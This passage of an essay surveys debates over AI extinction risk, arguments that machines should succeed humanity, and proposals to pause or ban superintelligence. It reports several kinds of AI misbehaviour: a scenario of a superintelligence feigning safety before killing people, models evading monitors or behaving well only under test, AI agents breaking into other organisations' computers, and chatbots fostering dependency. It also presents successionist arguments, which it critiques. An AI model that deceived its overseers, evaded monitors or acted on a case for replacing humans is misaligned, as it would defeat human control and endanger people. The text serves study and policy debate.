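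Pinker (2026) published a much longer reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, on 23 November. It began with the ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander had helped to write. A superintelligence cures most diseases, ends poverty and appears to be safe, then kills nearly everyone in mid-2030 with germs it has quietly spread through the major cities. Pinker notes that Alexander's estimates of the chance of extinction range from one in five to one in three. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire, quotes Pinker's description of such odds as "moods with decimal points".

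The joke is a fair criticism of false precision, but it does not show that the risk is negligible. Without a reliable number, an estimate of 0.1% is no more justified than one of 25%. The particular story is surely unlikely because it is so detailed, but it can still illustrate the more general possibility that a machine will behave well only until it no longer needs people.

Robbins observes that Alexander and Pinker both want governments to regulate AI and that neither wants a ban, which suggests that people may not need to agree on how probable the risk is before they agree on a plan. The two still differ over how much to do. Alexander wants an international agreement to slow AI down, which would cost far more than the safety engineering Pinker favours.

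### What makes a plan defensible

One way to choose without a probability is to look for a plan that does reasonably well in every scenario people take seriously. Researchers at RAND developed this into a method called robust decision making. An analyst tests each policy against many possible futures and records its regret in each one, which is the gap between its score and the best policy's score in that future. The table gives an example with invented scores out of 100.

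| Policy | If nobody can control the machines | If people can, given time | If the machines are safe anyway | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build at full speed | 0 | 20 | 100 | 80 |
| Build under limits | 60 | 90 | 85 | 20 |
| Prohibit for good | 80 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Building under limits is never far from the best option, so its maximum regret is the lowest of the three. Someone could choose it without deciding how likely each column is. But the result depends heavily on the 60. A Terran who thinks limits would fail against an uncontrollable machine would write 0 there. The regret for building under limits would then be 80, and prohibition would have the lowest maximum regret. People who cannot agree on a probability can still use a table like this to see that they need to argue about whether the limits would hold.

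A defensible plan should also be easy to reverse, because people acting without reliable estimates will often be wrong. A pause keeps the option of building later, but some precautions are hard to reverse. A government that sets up worldwide surveillance to find secret laboratories may keep it after the danger has passed. More's rule that every restriction should have a review date would help, provided the reviewers are free to end the restriction.

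The plan should state in advance what would change it. In 2012, Britain's Environment Agency published a plan for protecting London from floods until the end of the century, without relying on one forecast of sea level. Officials track the sea level and other measures, and bring forward or postpone major works, such as a replacement for the Thames Barrier, as the figures change. An AI plan could work similarly. For example, if outside testers found that a model evaded its monitors more often than an agreed limit, its developer would stop training more capable models until it had fixed the fault. If several models in a row passed, the developer could go further. The plan has to name the test, the limit, the person who decides and the action that follows, or a company under pressure will find reasons to carry on.

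Triggers need good information. The Korea Times' *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) argues for "prudence more than panic" and asks the United States Congress to make companies confidentially disclose dangerous capabilities and safety incidents. It also calls for clearer legal liability and stronger defences for critical infrastructure. Disclosure could give officials the kind of evidence that Anthropic cut from METR's report, but it would not help if a model learned to behave well only during tests.

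The sea also rises slowly enough for engineers to build a barrier after the warning. AI systems might become uncontrollable within months of a worrying result, while a treaty takes years to negotiate. Governments would therefore have to set the triggers low and agree on the response beforehand, accepting that some alarms will be false and may make patients wait longer for a treatment.

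## 2015 to 2026: the case for machine successors and the replies

Plans for managing the danger of superintelligence usually assume that people should try to prevent human extinction. The AI researcher Andrew Critch gave the name successionism to the view that it would be acceptable for machines to replace humanity. Some successionists think it would be wrong to prevent this. Moravec welcomed machine successors in the 1980s, when they were a distant prospect. Since 2015, some of the people who fund and build advanced AI have adopted the idea.

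### From a private remark to a public cause

In 2015 Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, quarrelled with Elon Musk at Musk's birthday party. According to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, the physicist Max Tegmark later recalled that Page called digital life the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Page also accused Musk of being a "specieist", someone who unfairly favours their own species, and Musk agreed that he was. The story comes mainly from Musk and Tegmark, and Page has said little about it in public, so Page's exact view is uncertain.

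Richard Sutton expressed a similar view in 2023, in a talk in Shanghai called "AI Succession". Sutton helped develop reinforcement learning, in which machines learn from rewards, and later shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. He told his audience to prepare for the succession from humans to AI and not to fear it. An interviewer later asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity. He answered that he did not think there was "anything sacred about human DNA", according to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*.

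Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began on social media in 2022. Its founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, posted as "Based Beff Jezos" and wanted people to develop AI as fast as possible. He took some of his language from the British philosopher Nick Land, who in the 1990s described capitalism and technology as a single process that was escaping human control. Land's essay "Meltdown" (1994) begins with a "technocapital singularity" and predicts that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future". An e/acc website presented the same singularity as something to look forward to and declared no affinity for biological humans. Verdon wrote cheerfully about ideas that Land had presented like a horror story.

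Not everyone who adopted the e/acc label wanted humans to disappear. The investor Marc Andreessen listed e/acc writers among his "patron saints" in a 2023 manifesto, but he also insisted in it that people will always be the masters of technology. For many supporters, e/acc probably meant little more than building faster with fewer rules.

Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, has been much more explicit. He held a symposium called "Worthy Successor," a term the Center for Genetics and Society reports as meaning an intelligence so powerful and wise that people would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. Faggella is less hurried than Verdon and has called for international rules on AI so that nobody builds an unworthy successor first.

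In September 2025 Faggella held an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that attendees included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that influence American AI policy. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said at the event that he wanted AI to remain a tool. Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with Carson.

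Over drinks afterwards, a biologist proposed merging people with AI and then letting the AI direct both its own evolution and ours. He accepted that only a select group of people would survive. A researcher from a large AI company was content for no humans to survive. He said the human spirit would in some sense live on, because AI had learned from human writing.

Carson's presence shows that not everyone who attended agreed. Nobody has published a reliable count of successionists. According to Qureshi (2026), the journalist Jasmine Sun found that the motives of people building AI in San Francisco include belief in a worthy successor, optimism for humanity, and a belief that nobody can stop the technology. Futurism reports that the computer scientist Jaron Lanier thinks successionists are few but hold very influential positions.

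### Musk's bootloader

Musk has publicly changed his position. In August 2014 he wrote on Twitter that he hoped people were "not just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* begins with that post. A boot loader is a small program that starts a computer's main software and is then no longer needed. On 5 October 2026 he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) describes the later statement as a recasting of his old warning.

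The philosopher Émile Torres collected reactions to the post in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026). Gary Marcus called it terrifying that the richest man in the world was ready to replace humans with machines. Dean Ball of OpenAI also took Musk to mean that people were building a successor species. In *Elon Musk hopes his new factory will help AI supplant life* (2026), Mother Jones connected the post to the huge chip factory that Musk's companies are building in Texas. The magazine asked xAI, Musk's AI company, whether successionism was its policy, and xAI did not immediately respond.

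The sentence is compatible with human survival, since someone could think that launching superintelligence into space would be a success for humanity and still want people to be there to see it. In a podcast on 1 December, Musk said that he wanted both humanity and AI to thrive, according to Gândul's *Elon Musk, teorii uluitoare despre extratereștri, roboți și Dumnezeu* (2026). But after Musk's interview with Dwarkesh Patel early in the year, thezvi had concluded in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* (2026) that Musk did not seem very concerned about human survival, so long as the AIs were conscious and intelligent.

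Musk's summer interview with The Economist may explain the change. Teslarati's *Elon Musk explains what happens when AI outsmarts all of us* reports that he put the chance of AI contributing to human extinction at 10 to 20%. He expected people to lose meaningful control in about ten years, thought nobody could realistically stop the technology, and concluded it was better to keep building and hope. Someone who believes this has a reason to look for something good in the outcome, which seems a likelier reading of Musk than a settled wish for human extinction.

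### Better lives

Successionists give several different arguments, and a reply to one may not touch the others. The philosopher Derek Shiller gave one of the most careful in "In Defense of Artificial Replacement" (2017). His premises are roughly these:

- If people can give future generations a much better world at a fairly small cost to themselves, they have a strong moral reason to do so.
- People will probably be able to create artificial beings with whatever physical and mental traits they choose.
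- These beings could have much better lives than humans, and would make better use of the planet's resources.

Shiller concludes that people should engineer their own extinction. They could do this without killing anyone, by having no more children and leaving the planet to the machines.

The loss would probably not be small. Many people want children more than anything else. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued that much of what people do would lose its point if nobody came after them. A scientist looking for a cancer treatment that will take fifty years to develop would have little reason to continue if there were going to be no patients. But a mathematician might continue if machines were going to read the proofs.

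Philosophers also disagree about whether people have a duty to create happy beings. In 1973 Jan Narveson wrote that we should favour making people happy but be neutral about creating happy people. On his view, a couple who decide against having a child do not wrong the child, because the child never exists. If Narveson is right, the excellent lives that machines could have give people no strong reason to make room for them. Shiller's argument works best for someone who thinks the total amount of good in the future is what counts, as Bostrom's calculation about the stars assumed.

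A more familiar objection is that the machines might feel nothing. They could build cities around every star with no one to enjoy them. No one has a reliable test for consciousness in a machine. Asking the machine helps very little, because a system that has learned from human writing can describe feelings whether or not it has any.

Uncertainty about consciousness does not by itself defeat Shiller's argument. Suppose the machines have a 20% chance of being conscious and, if conscious, would get ten times as much value as people do from the same resources. In the table, a wholly human future has a value of 1.

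| Who gets the resources | If machines are conscious (20%) | If they are not (80%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Half each | 5.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Machines only | 10 | 0 | 2 |

Someone who maximises expected value would give everything to the machines, despite a four-in-five chance that this leaves the universe worthless, while someone who wants to avoid the worst outcome would keep some humans. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that doubt about consciousness is a stronger argument for keeping people than for never building the machines.

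The table also assumes that people and machines have to share a fixed stock of resources. They might have to while the machines depended on the earth's metals and energy. But the Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, and machines could travel between them much more easily than people. If the machines left the sun and its planets to humanity, they would give up about a hundred-billionth of the galaxy's stars. Machines that would wipe out humanity to avoid so small a loss would not be very good successors. Shiller's conclusion therefore depends on keeping the machines on one planet, because if they can leave, people could have good successors without dying out.

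### Descendants

In "What Are Reasonable AI Fears?" (2023) and other essays, the economist Robin Hanson points out that descendants come to differ greatly from their ancestors, in values as well as in technology. A farmer from the year 1000 would find much of modern life shocking. Each generation also loses control to the next. People accept all this when the descendants are human. He argues that AIs would be descendants too, since they come out of human culture, and that much of the fear of them is prejudice against beings who seem different.

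He does not ask anyone to die. He thinks that if AIs and people live under the same property laws, people could own shares and live comfortably on the income, as pensioners do. This depends on those laws lasting and on machines not outbidding people for land, as Kulveit and colleagues feared they might.

It also matters how the successors inherit from people. A stranger who memorized a family's letters would know a lot about the family but would not become its heir. A child shares its parents' fears, pleasures and need for company because it has the same kind of body and brain. A system trained on human writing may share these things or may only be good at writing about them, and its makers can't yet tell which.

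Sutton also compares AIs to children, and asks whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. Parents would not, but societies do restrain dangerous adults with police and prisons, and no child grows up able to overpower everyone else on earth.

Nina Panickssery, an AI safety researcher, gives a different reply in "Why I Am Not a Successionist" (2025). She concedes that a definition of value that requires biological humans would be hard to justify. She objects to replacing humanity because she prefers her own kind. She would not agree to have her relatives killed or sterilised so that kinder, happier people could replace them, and she feels the same way about humanity.

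Successionists may answer that racists have also appealed to a preference for their own kind. But partiality is not always wrong. A mother may spend her savings on her own daughter's education even if another child would benefit more, though she may not steal from that child to do it. By the same standard, people may decline to create successors, because this takes nothing from anyone who exists. If conscious machines did exist, partiality would not entitle people to torture or enslave them. Opposing the creation of successors requires only this limited partiality.

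Panickssery also accepts very gradual change, as long as each generation endorses the next. She is therefore closer to Hanson than she first appears, and neither would object much if people changed themselves over ten thousand years until they were no longer recognisably human. They disagree about whether AIs count as family, and about whether replacement within a lifetime is like the ordinary succession of generations. Panickssery has the better case on speed, at least, because parents have decades to get to know their children, argue with them and influence them before handing anything over.

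### Inevitability

In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton gave four steps that he thinks lead to succession:

- No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people do not agree on how the world should be run.
- Researchers will work out how intelligence works.
- They will not stop at the human level.
- Over time, the most intelligent beings gain resources and power.

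He concluded that the future belongs to AIs or to people whom AI has enhanced.

The steps are plausible but not certain. Humanity has held back from some technologies without everyone agreeing to do so. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, and some countries have never banned human cloning, yet nobody is known to have cloned a person. But human cloning is easier to forgo than AI because it would bring little profit and no military advantage.

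The last step also needs qualification. The most intelligent people rarely rule, although differences between people are small compared with the gap Sutton has in mind. Musk told The Economist that it is hard to imagine a chimpanzee being in charge of humans, and he expects the gap between people and AI to become similar. But people start from a better position than chimpanzees did, because they design the AIs and can choose, at least at first, what the AIs learn and which machines they connect to.

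Even if Sutton is right that succession is inevitable, it would not follow that succession is good. Death is inevitable too, but doctors still treat patients and murder is still a crime. Believing in inevitability can also lead people to give up choices they still have. In an essay that Kulveit quotes, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil claim that the only real choice is whether to hasten the technological revolution or wait for others to begin it. But people could still influence when an inevitable succession happens, what kind of machines succeed them and whether anyone dies in the process. A delay of fifty years, for example, would let most people alive today live out their lives.

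Sutton argues that succession will happen and that we should not fear it. The second claim does not follow from the first, so he supports it by treating AIs as children. This makes his case for welcoming succession no stronger than the argument from descendants.

### Cosmic and evolutionary value

Verdon and his supporters derive a purpose from physics. They cite the physicist Jeremy England, who proposed that matter with a steady supply of energy can tend to arrange itself in ways that absorb more of it. They infer that the universe favours whatever captures energy most effectively, that life and intelligence are the best examples so far, and that people ought to help the process along, with advanced AI as the next stage. Vox quotes Verdon as saying that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

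England's proposal describes what matter does under certain conditions, but it doesn't show that people ought to do more of the same. A fire would release the energy stored in a library much faster than its readers would, and that isn't a reason to burn the library down. If the universe tends toward this process as strongly as e/acc writers claim, their help would also make little difference.

The biologist Thomas Henry Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, gave the classic reply in an 1893 lecture, "Evolution and Ethics". He argued that society makes moral progress by fighting natural selection, not by imitating it. Joy gave Moravec much the same answer a century later.

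Land is harder to refute in this way, because he was mostly describing a process he thought nobody could direct. His account offers little reason to help that process along. Verdon turned the description into an instruction, which required a moral argument that he did not give.

Faggella bases his argument on consciousness, which he thinks may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. He compares humanity to a torch that carries this flame, and asks why people should insist on remaining the torch if AI could carry the flame further and have experiences that people cannot imagine. His premises are that conscious life has value wherever it exists, that machines could have far more of it, and that people should prefer the future with the most value.

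The comparison works against Faggella in one way, because a flame can pass to a second torch without anyone putting out the first. His main difficulty is explaining how anyone could recognise a worthy successor. He has written of a kind of being that is above man "as man is above rodents". A rat judging humanity would probably think about traps and poison, and would learn nothing about music or hospitals. If the gap between people and their successors were that wide, people could not tell whether the machine was wiser or merely alien and dangerous. A machine close enough to people for them to judge might not be good enough for him. He has also defined a worthy successor as one that people would gladly choose, so he relies on human judgement although he denies that human preferences should settle the matter.

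Faggella sometimes calls what he values "potentia", roughly the whole range of powers by which living things survive and act. By this measure, a miserable empire that conquered every galaxy would rate very highly, but most people would not want to give up their lives for it. If he replied that he also requires consciousness, the empire would still qualify, because miserable beings are conscious. To exclude it, he would have to require happiness, kindness or something else that people already recognise as good.

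### Consent

Almost nobody has agreed to any of this. Torres writes that about 8.3 billion of the world's roughly 8.3 billion people do not want machines to take over. That figure is rhetoric, not a survey result, and the guests in New York are exceptions. Still, it would be very surprising if most people wanted their families to die out. In an appendix to *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit, the first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, notes that most people want their children to inherit the future, and concludes that successionists could get their way mainly by force or trickery.

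A successionist might correctly say that nobody consented to the industrial revolution either, and that there would be very few changes if each one needed everyone's agreement. But people who disliked factories could usually go on living, and later generations could pass laws about working hours and smoke. Neither is possible after extinction, which also defeats the purposes of people who took no part in the decision, including those working for their grandchildren.

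Voluntary extinction would be harder to condemn, because it is not clear who could complain if every couple freely decided not to have children. But clever machines could make it hard to establish that those decisions were free. Kulveit observes that some versions of ChatGPT, without being especially wise, have already persuaded users to become emotionally dependent on them and to campaign for AI rights. If a superintelligence persuaded people to let it succeed them, they could not easily tell whether it had manipulated them.

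A majority vote would not solve the problem either, since the outvoted minority would lose everything. The obvious solution is to let anyone who wants to remain human do so and have children, with enough land and energy to live on. Humanity would then survive alongside the machines.

### Alexander's conditions

In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), Scott Alexander asked what would make a successor acceptable to him. He compared two stories. In one, AIs and cyborgs settle the galaxy, argue about politics, make art that people could not understand and remember humanity fondly. In the other, an unconscious machine kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. He thought the likely outcome lay somewhere between them, and that it could be basically fine or catastrophic depending on the details. He hoped that successionists were thinking about whether the machines would:

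- be conscious;
- exist as separate individuals, more like a nation than a hive mind;
- have art, philosophy and curiosity that went beyond what they needed for some other goal;
- take over without force.

Alexander did not expect all of these things to come about automatically. A paperclip-making machine would study physics, because physics is useful for making paperclips, but music may be an accident of how human brains developed, and training a machine hard for one purpose could remove anything like it. He also doubted that people would merge with AI in time to matter, since they have never merged with earlier technologies such as swords or cars.

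His list mixes conditions nearly everyone would require with his own preferences. A happy, kind hive mind might be a good successor, and he does not show otherwise. The condition about force is different because it protects people who are alive now. To explain it, he imagined an alien fleet coming to kill humanity and take the earth. Even if the aliens were more advanced and had hopes and dreams, he would want people to defend themselves, and he bet that Page would too. He thinks rights to life, liberty and property outweigh any comparison of which species is better.

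But a rule against force would not stop machines from outbidding people for land, so a successor that met all of Alexander's conditions might still leave people with nowhere to live. He would need to add a condition that people keep enough to live on and some say in what happens to them.

Alexander concluded that making a successor worth being proud of takes the same work as making one that people could trust with such decisions. If he is right, a careful successionist and someone who wants AI to serve people have the same reason to solve alignment before building a superintelligence, and would disagree only about what to do after that.

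### Protector or successor

The successionists and their critics disagree largely about values, but most public argument over AI and extinction seems to be about something else. *Why They Disagree*, by Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong, examines that argument using the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews with many of the best-known people in AI. The paper appeared in December 2025, and a later, enlarged version covers nearly all of the podcast's first 493 episodes, from April 2018 to March 2026, and contains 1,943 conclusions about the risks and effects of AI.

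AI models did most of the reading. Claude and a DeepSeek model separately identified each guest's conclusions and the chain of premises behind them, and GPT-4.1 then compared the two versions and produced a final one. The models labelled each premise as a fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value judgement. The researchers then paired optimistic chains with pessimistic ones from other speakers, which gave 9,182 pairs on existential risk. The models looked for the root of each disagreement, the point that would have to be settled before the rest could be resolved.

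About 40% of the roots of disagreement were claims about causes, about 26% were forecasts, 19% were facts, and only 11% were value judgements. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up and whether good AIs could repair the damage done by bad ones.

The researchers grouped the causal arguments under thirteen questions, one of which was whether advanced AI would be humanity's protector or its successor. They found 20 optimistic and 16 pessimistic chains on this question. The table shows the most common.

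| Side | Line of argument | Chains | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | AI removes other threats, such as nuclear war and engineered germs | 6 | 5 |
| Optimistic | AI carries life or its legacy beyond the earth, even if humans die | 4 | 4 |
| Optimistic | A future of people, machines or hybrids is not threatening in itself | 3 | 3 |
| Pessimistic | AI makes humans obsolete and takes over the dominant role | 7 | 6 |
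| Pessimistic | The end of all consciousness would destroy all value | 3 | 2 |
| Pessimistic | Machines outlast fragile humans over cosmic time | 2 | 2 |

Four optimists counted it as good news that machines could carry on after humans had died, while two pessimists gave a similar forecast as a reason for gloom. More evidence about AI would not settle their disagreement, because they already expect much the same future. On this question, at least, values matter more than the overall figures suggest.

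The numbers are small, and one podcast host chose all the guests, so they do not show how common each view is in the industry or among the public. Two doctoral students checked a sample of 200 extracted chains and accepted 196 without reservation. This supports the models' reading of what the guests said, but it is weaker evidence that the models found the true root of each disagreement.

### Why the belief spreads

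Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* is mainly about why people come to hold such beliefs, whether or not they are true. Memetics is the study of how ideas compete and spread, somewhat as genes do. He thinks people who build AI are under unusual strain. Many know the arguments that it could end in catastrophe, yet they work to speed it up and want to think of themselves as good. They also feel sad about becoming obsolete, dread extinction and want to be on the winning side. And they have grown up with the idea that technical progress generally makes life better.

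Successionism removes the strain by treating the machines as humanity's rightful heirs, which makes the engineer who builds them a hero and the end of humanity a happy ending. Kulveit argues that people assemble this belief from ideas already in circulation, including disgust at human cruelty, the expansion of moral concern to new groups, and the notion that history has a direction. AI systems may help spread it, because systems that claim to be conscious can win users' sympathy.

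A commenter objected that Kulveit was explaining his opponents' psychology before answering their arguments, and that someone could write much the same essay about people who fear AI. The criticism is fair, because a comforting belief can still be true, and fear of the end of the world has its own attractions, such as the feeling of being one of the few who understand. Kulveit replied that he had somewhat similar concerns about beliefs in doom. His account can't show that Shiller or Hanson is wrong, but it gives a builder of AI a good reason to test any theory that makes him the hero more carefully than he otherwise would.

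### What the label leaves out

In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (October 2026), Torres objects that the word "successionism" draws attention to people who want separate machines to displace humanity, and away from a larger group who want to become digital beings themselves. In de Garis's terms, the first group are Cosmists and the second are Cyborgs. Torres calls both "pro-extinctionist" because ordinary humans would disappear either way.

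Sam Altman has argued that people will need to merge with machines, and signed up with a company that planned to preserve his brain for later digitisation. Dario Amodei has written that digital human minds might one day help humanity go beyond its physical limits. Neither calls himself a successionist. Vox distinguished the people in New York who hoped to keep some version of humanity going from those who did not.

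Torres separates two steps: people first create or become a new species, and that species then replaces humanity. Those who accept only the first step hold what Torres calls the coexistence view. Torres considers this view implausible because superior beings would have no use for ordinary people, who would still take up space and resources.

This warning is serious, since people who rely on coexistence need to explain what would make it last. But it is a forecast, and a person who wants coexistence does not want extinction just because someone else predicts that coexistence will fail. Torres admits that Amodei would probably never say in public that humans should die out, and offers no evidence that Amodei thinks so in private. People also protect some things they have no use for, as when they set aside land for gorillas. But they destroy a great deal of gorilla habitat too, so the comparison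 is only partly comforting.

Torres calls Alexander a pro-extinctionist too. In his open letter to Pinker, Alexander did oppose a permanent ban on smarter-than-human AI, calling it a choice between lasting childhood and "an early grave". But his 2024 conditions included a refusal to accept replacement by force, which is hard to reconcile with wanting humanity gone.

A voter who wants to remain an ordinary human and have human grandchildren still has reason to question anyone who plans to create much more powerful beings, whatever label that person uses. The voter could ask what would stop those beings from taking everything, and what would happen to people who decline to join them.

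## 2023 to 2026: from a six-month pause to bills banning superintelligence

People who want no machine successors have mostly asked companies and governments to stop work on the most capable systems. In March 2023 they asked for a six-month pause. In September 2026 two members of the United States Congress introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and allow prison sentences for people who built it.

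### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose one if the laboratories did not act quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. The signatories also asked whether people should develop minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us".

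More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. No large laboratory is known to have paused in response, and Musk launched xAI the same year. The request was also hard to apply because OpenAI had not published how much computing power it used to train GPT-4, and nobody could tell before training whether a new system would be more powerful than GPT-4.

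Eliezer Yudkowsky did not sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. In Time magazine, he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs and wrote that countries should be willing to bomb a data centre that violated the ban. A six-month pause is easier to accept, but it can end before anyone has solved the problem.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the same institute published a shorter and more demanding text, the Statement on Superintelligence. *Superintelligence ban*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, reproduces its wording. The signatories, among them Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the businessman Richard Branson, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. They would lift it only when two conditions held:

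- there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably";
- there was "strong public buy-in".

The signatories' prohibition is in effect a pause, possibly a very long one, because they set conditions for ending it. They did not say how many scientists make a broad consensus. If Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both had to agree, work might never restart, whereas a 60% threshold could let it restart while thousands of specialists still expected a disaster.

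The condition that the public support superintelligence responds to the complaint that AI companies are gambling with other people's lives. Even if every scientist thought a superintelligence was safe, voters could refuse it because it would leave them with no say in how they were governed. But the signatories did not specify whose support counts. A majority of Americans could approve a machine that most people in India or Nigeria did not want.

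### The draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) turned the demand into a legal text in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would limit the size of training runs, ban research towards superintelligence, and keep today's safe applications available. This proposal is also conditional, because the halt would last only until development could go ahead safely.

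The draft measures training in operations, the additions and multiplications a computer performs. It forbids training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and requires supervision of those above 10²². The limit is roughly a twentieth of what OpenAI had used by 2023, since outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵. Governments would also register any group of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s, the Nvidia chip that many laboratories used in 2023 and 2024. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a group too small to require registration could not break the limit quickly.

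In the United States, a bill of 25 March 2026 by Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI (U.S. Senate, 2026). In September he proposed such a law himself. The table compares these demands.

| Demand | What would stop | Who would stop it | Until when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Laboratories, or governments if they refused | At least six months |
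| Statement, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Not stated | Scientific consensus and strong public support |
| MIRI draft, November 2025 | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | A coalition led by the United States and China | Development can go ahead without the danger |
| Data-centre bill, March 2026 | Building new data centres | The United States | Congress passes an AI safety law |
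| Sanders and Casar bill, September 2026: pause | Developing advanced AI | The United States | A new department has staff and rules |
| Sanders and Casar bill, September 2026: ban | Superintelligence | The United States, then other countries by treaty | No end |

Only the ban in the last row is permanent. A later Congress could repeal it, but the ban's supporters would not have to say in advance what would persuade them to support repeal.

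### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders announced the bill on 3 September 2026 with Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, his office justified the bill mainly by citing that summer's incidents, in which AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other organisations' computers. It added that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover what its agents had done. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, Sanders introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House bill, H.R. 10538, a day later.

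The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, changed their definition of superintelligence in those three weeks. The definition in their first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system able to "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. On the day they published it, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that the model might qualify as AGI. If he was right, that definition could have outlawed a product already on sale.

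The version they introduced is narrower. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that it would outlaw any system that meets either of two definitions. The first is a system that outperforms people at most kinds of mental work, and the second is one that could work out how to wipe out humanity or strip it of power, and then do so. The second definition covers machines replacing people in control as well as human extinction, and it would apply to a machine that was poor at most jobs but very good at seizing power.

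The pause covers far more than the ban. It would apply to any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a figure that the head of the new department would adjust every year. Ten thousand H100 chips can do that much computation in about a month, and several dozen existing models probably meet the threshold. Companies could keep offering models they had already released, but The Standard reports that they could not train, modify or fine-tune (further train) covered systems, or release new ones. Unless the bill makes an exception for repairs, a company that found a dangerous ability in a released model could not retrain the model to remove it.

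The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. That could take years. The Senate did not confirm the first director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau until July 2013, three years after Congress created the agency. A president could also prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by quickly filling them with people who favoured weak rules.

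After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that they would submit plans before development and get final approval before release. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that the department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, change it or disable it.

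Sanders and Casar also want to limit the use of AI to build AI. Roll Call lists a system's ability to modify its own functions among the "precursor characteristics" that the bill would ban, along with the ability to deceive people and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Stan describes self-modification only as a warning sign for the department to watch. In a press release that the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Casar said the bill would immediately halt AI's capacity "to develop new AI instead of humans".

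This could matter sooner than the ban on superintelligence. Claude already led about a quarter of research and development at Anthropic in August. A strict reading might require the company to give that work back to people, which would slow the work and make a sudden jump in ability less likely. A loose reading would change little, because the company could point to the humans who supervise Claude. The difficult case is an AI that writes most of its successor's code while an engineer approves the code without reading all of it.

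People who recklessly broke certain provisions of the bill could get up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Others could be banned from the industry for ten years. A company could face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains that the company would be forced to dissolve, lose its charter and permanently stop doing business. These penalties might well deter a listed company with lawyers and shareholders, but they would do less to deter someone who expected a superintelligence to put them beyond the reach of any court.

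### Recognising a superintelligence in advance

Developers often learn what a system can do only after they have trained it. A law against building superintelligence might therefore be enforced only after the machine exists, when punishing the developer may no longer help anybody. The part of the definition about destroying humanity is especially hard to test, because testers can't run the full experiment. They can test individual abilities, such as whether a system can break into a power company's network, but then have to judge whether those abilities together would be enough to destroy humanity.

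Drafters of bans reply that the law should forbid the steps that lead to a superintelligence. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appears on the website of a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. It would presume that any unauthorised AI development above its limits was aimed at superintelligence. An inspector would have to prove only that the builders had used too much computing power without permission, not what the machine could do or what they intended. Countries treat explosives similarly, in that storing a tonne of dynamite without a licence is a crime even if the owner doesn't plan to blow anything up.

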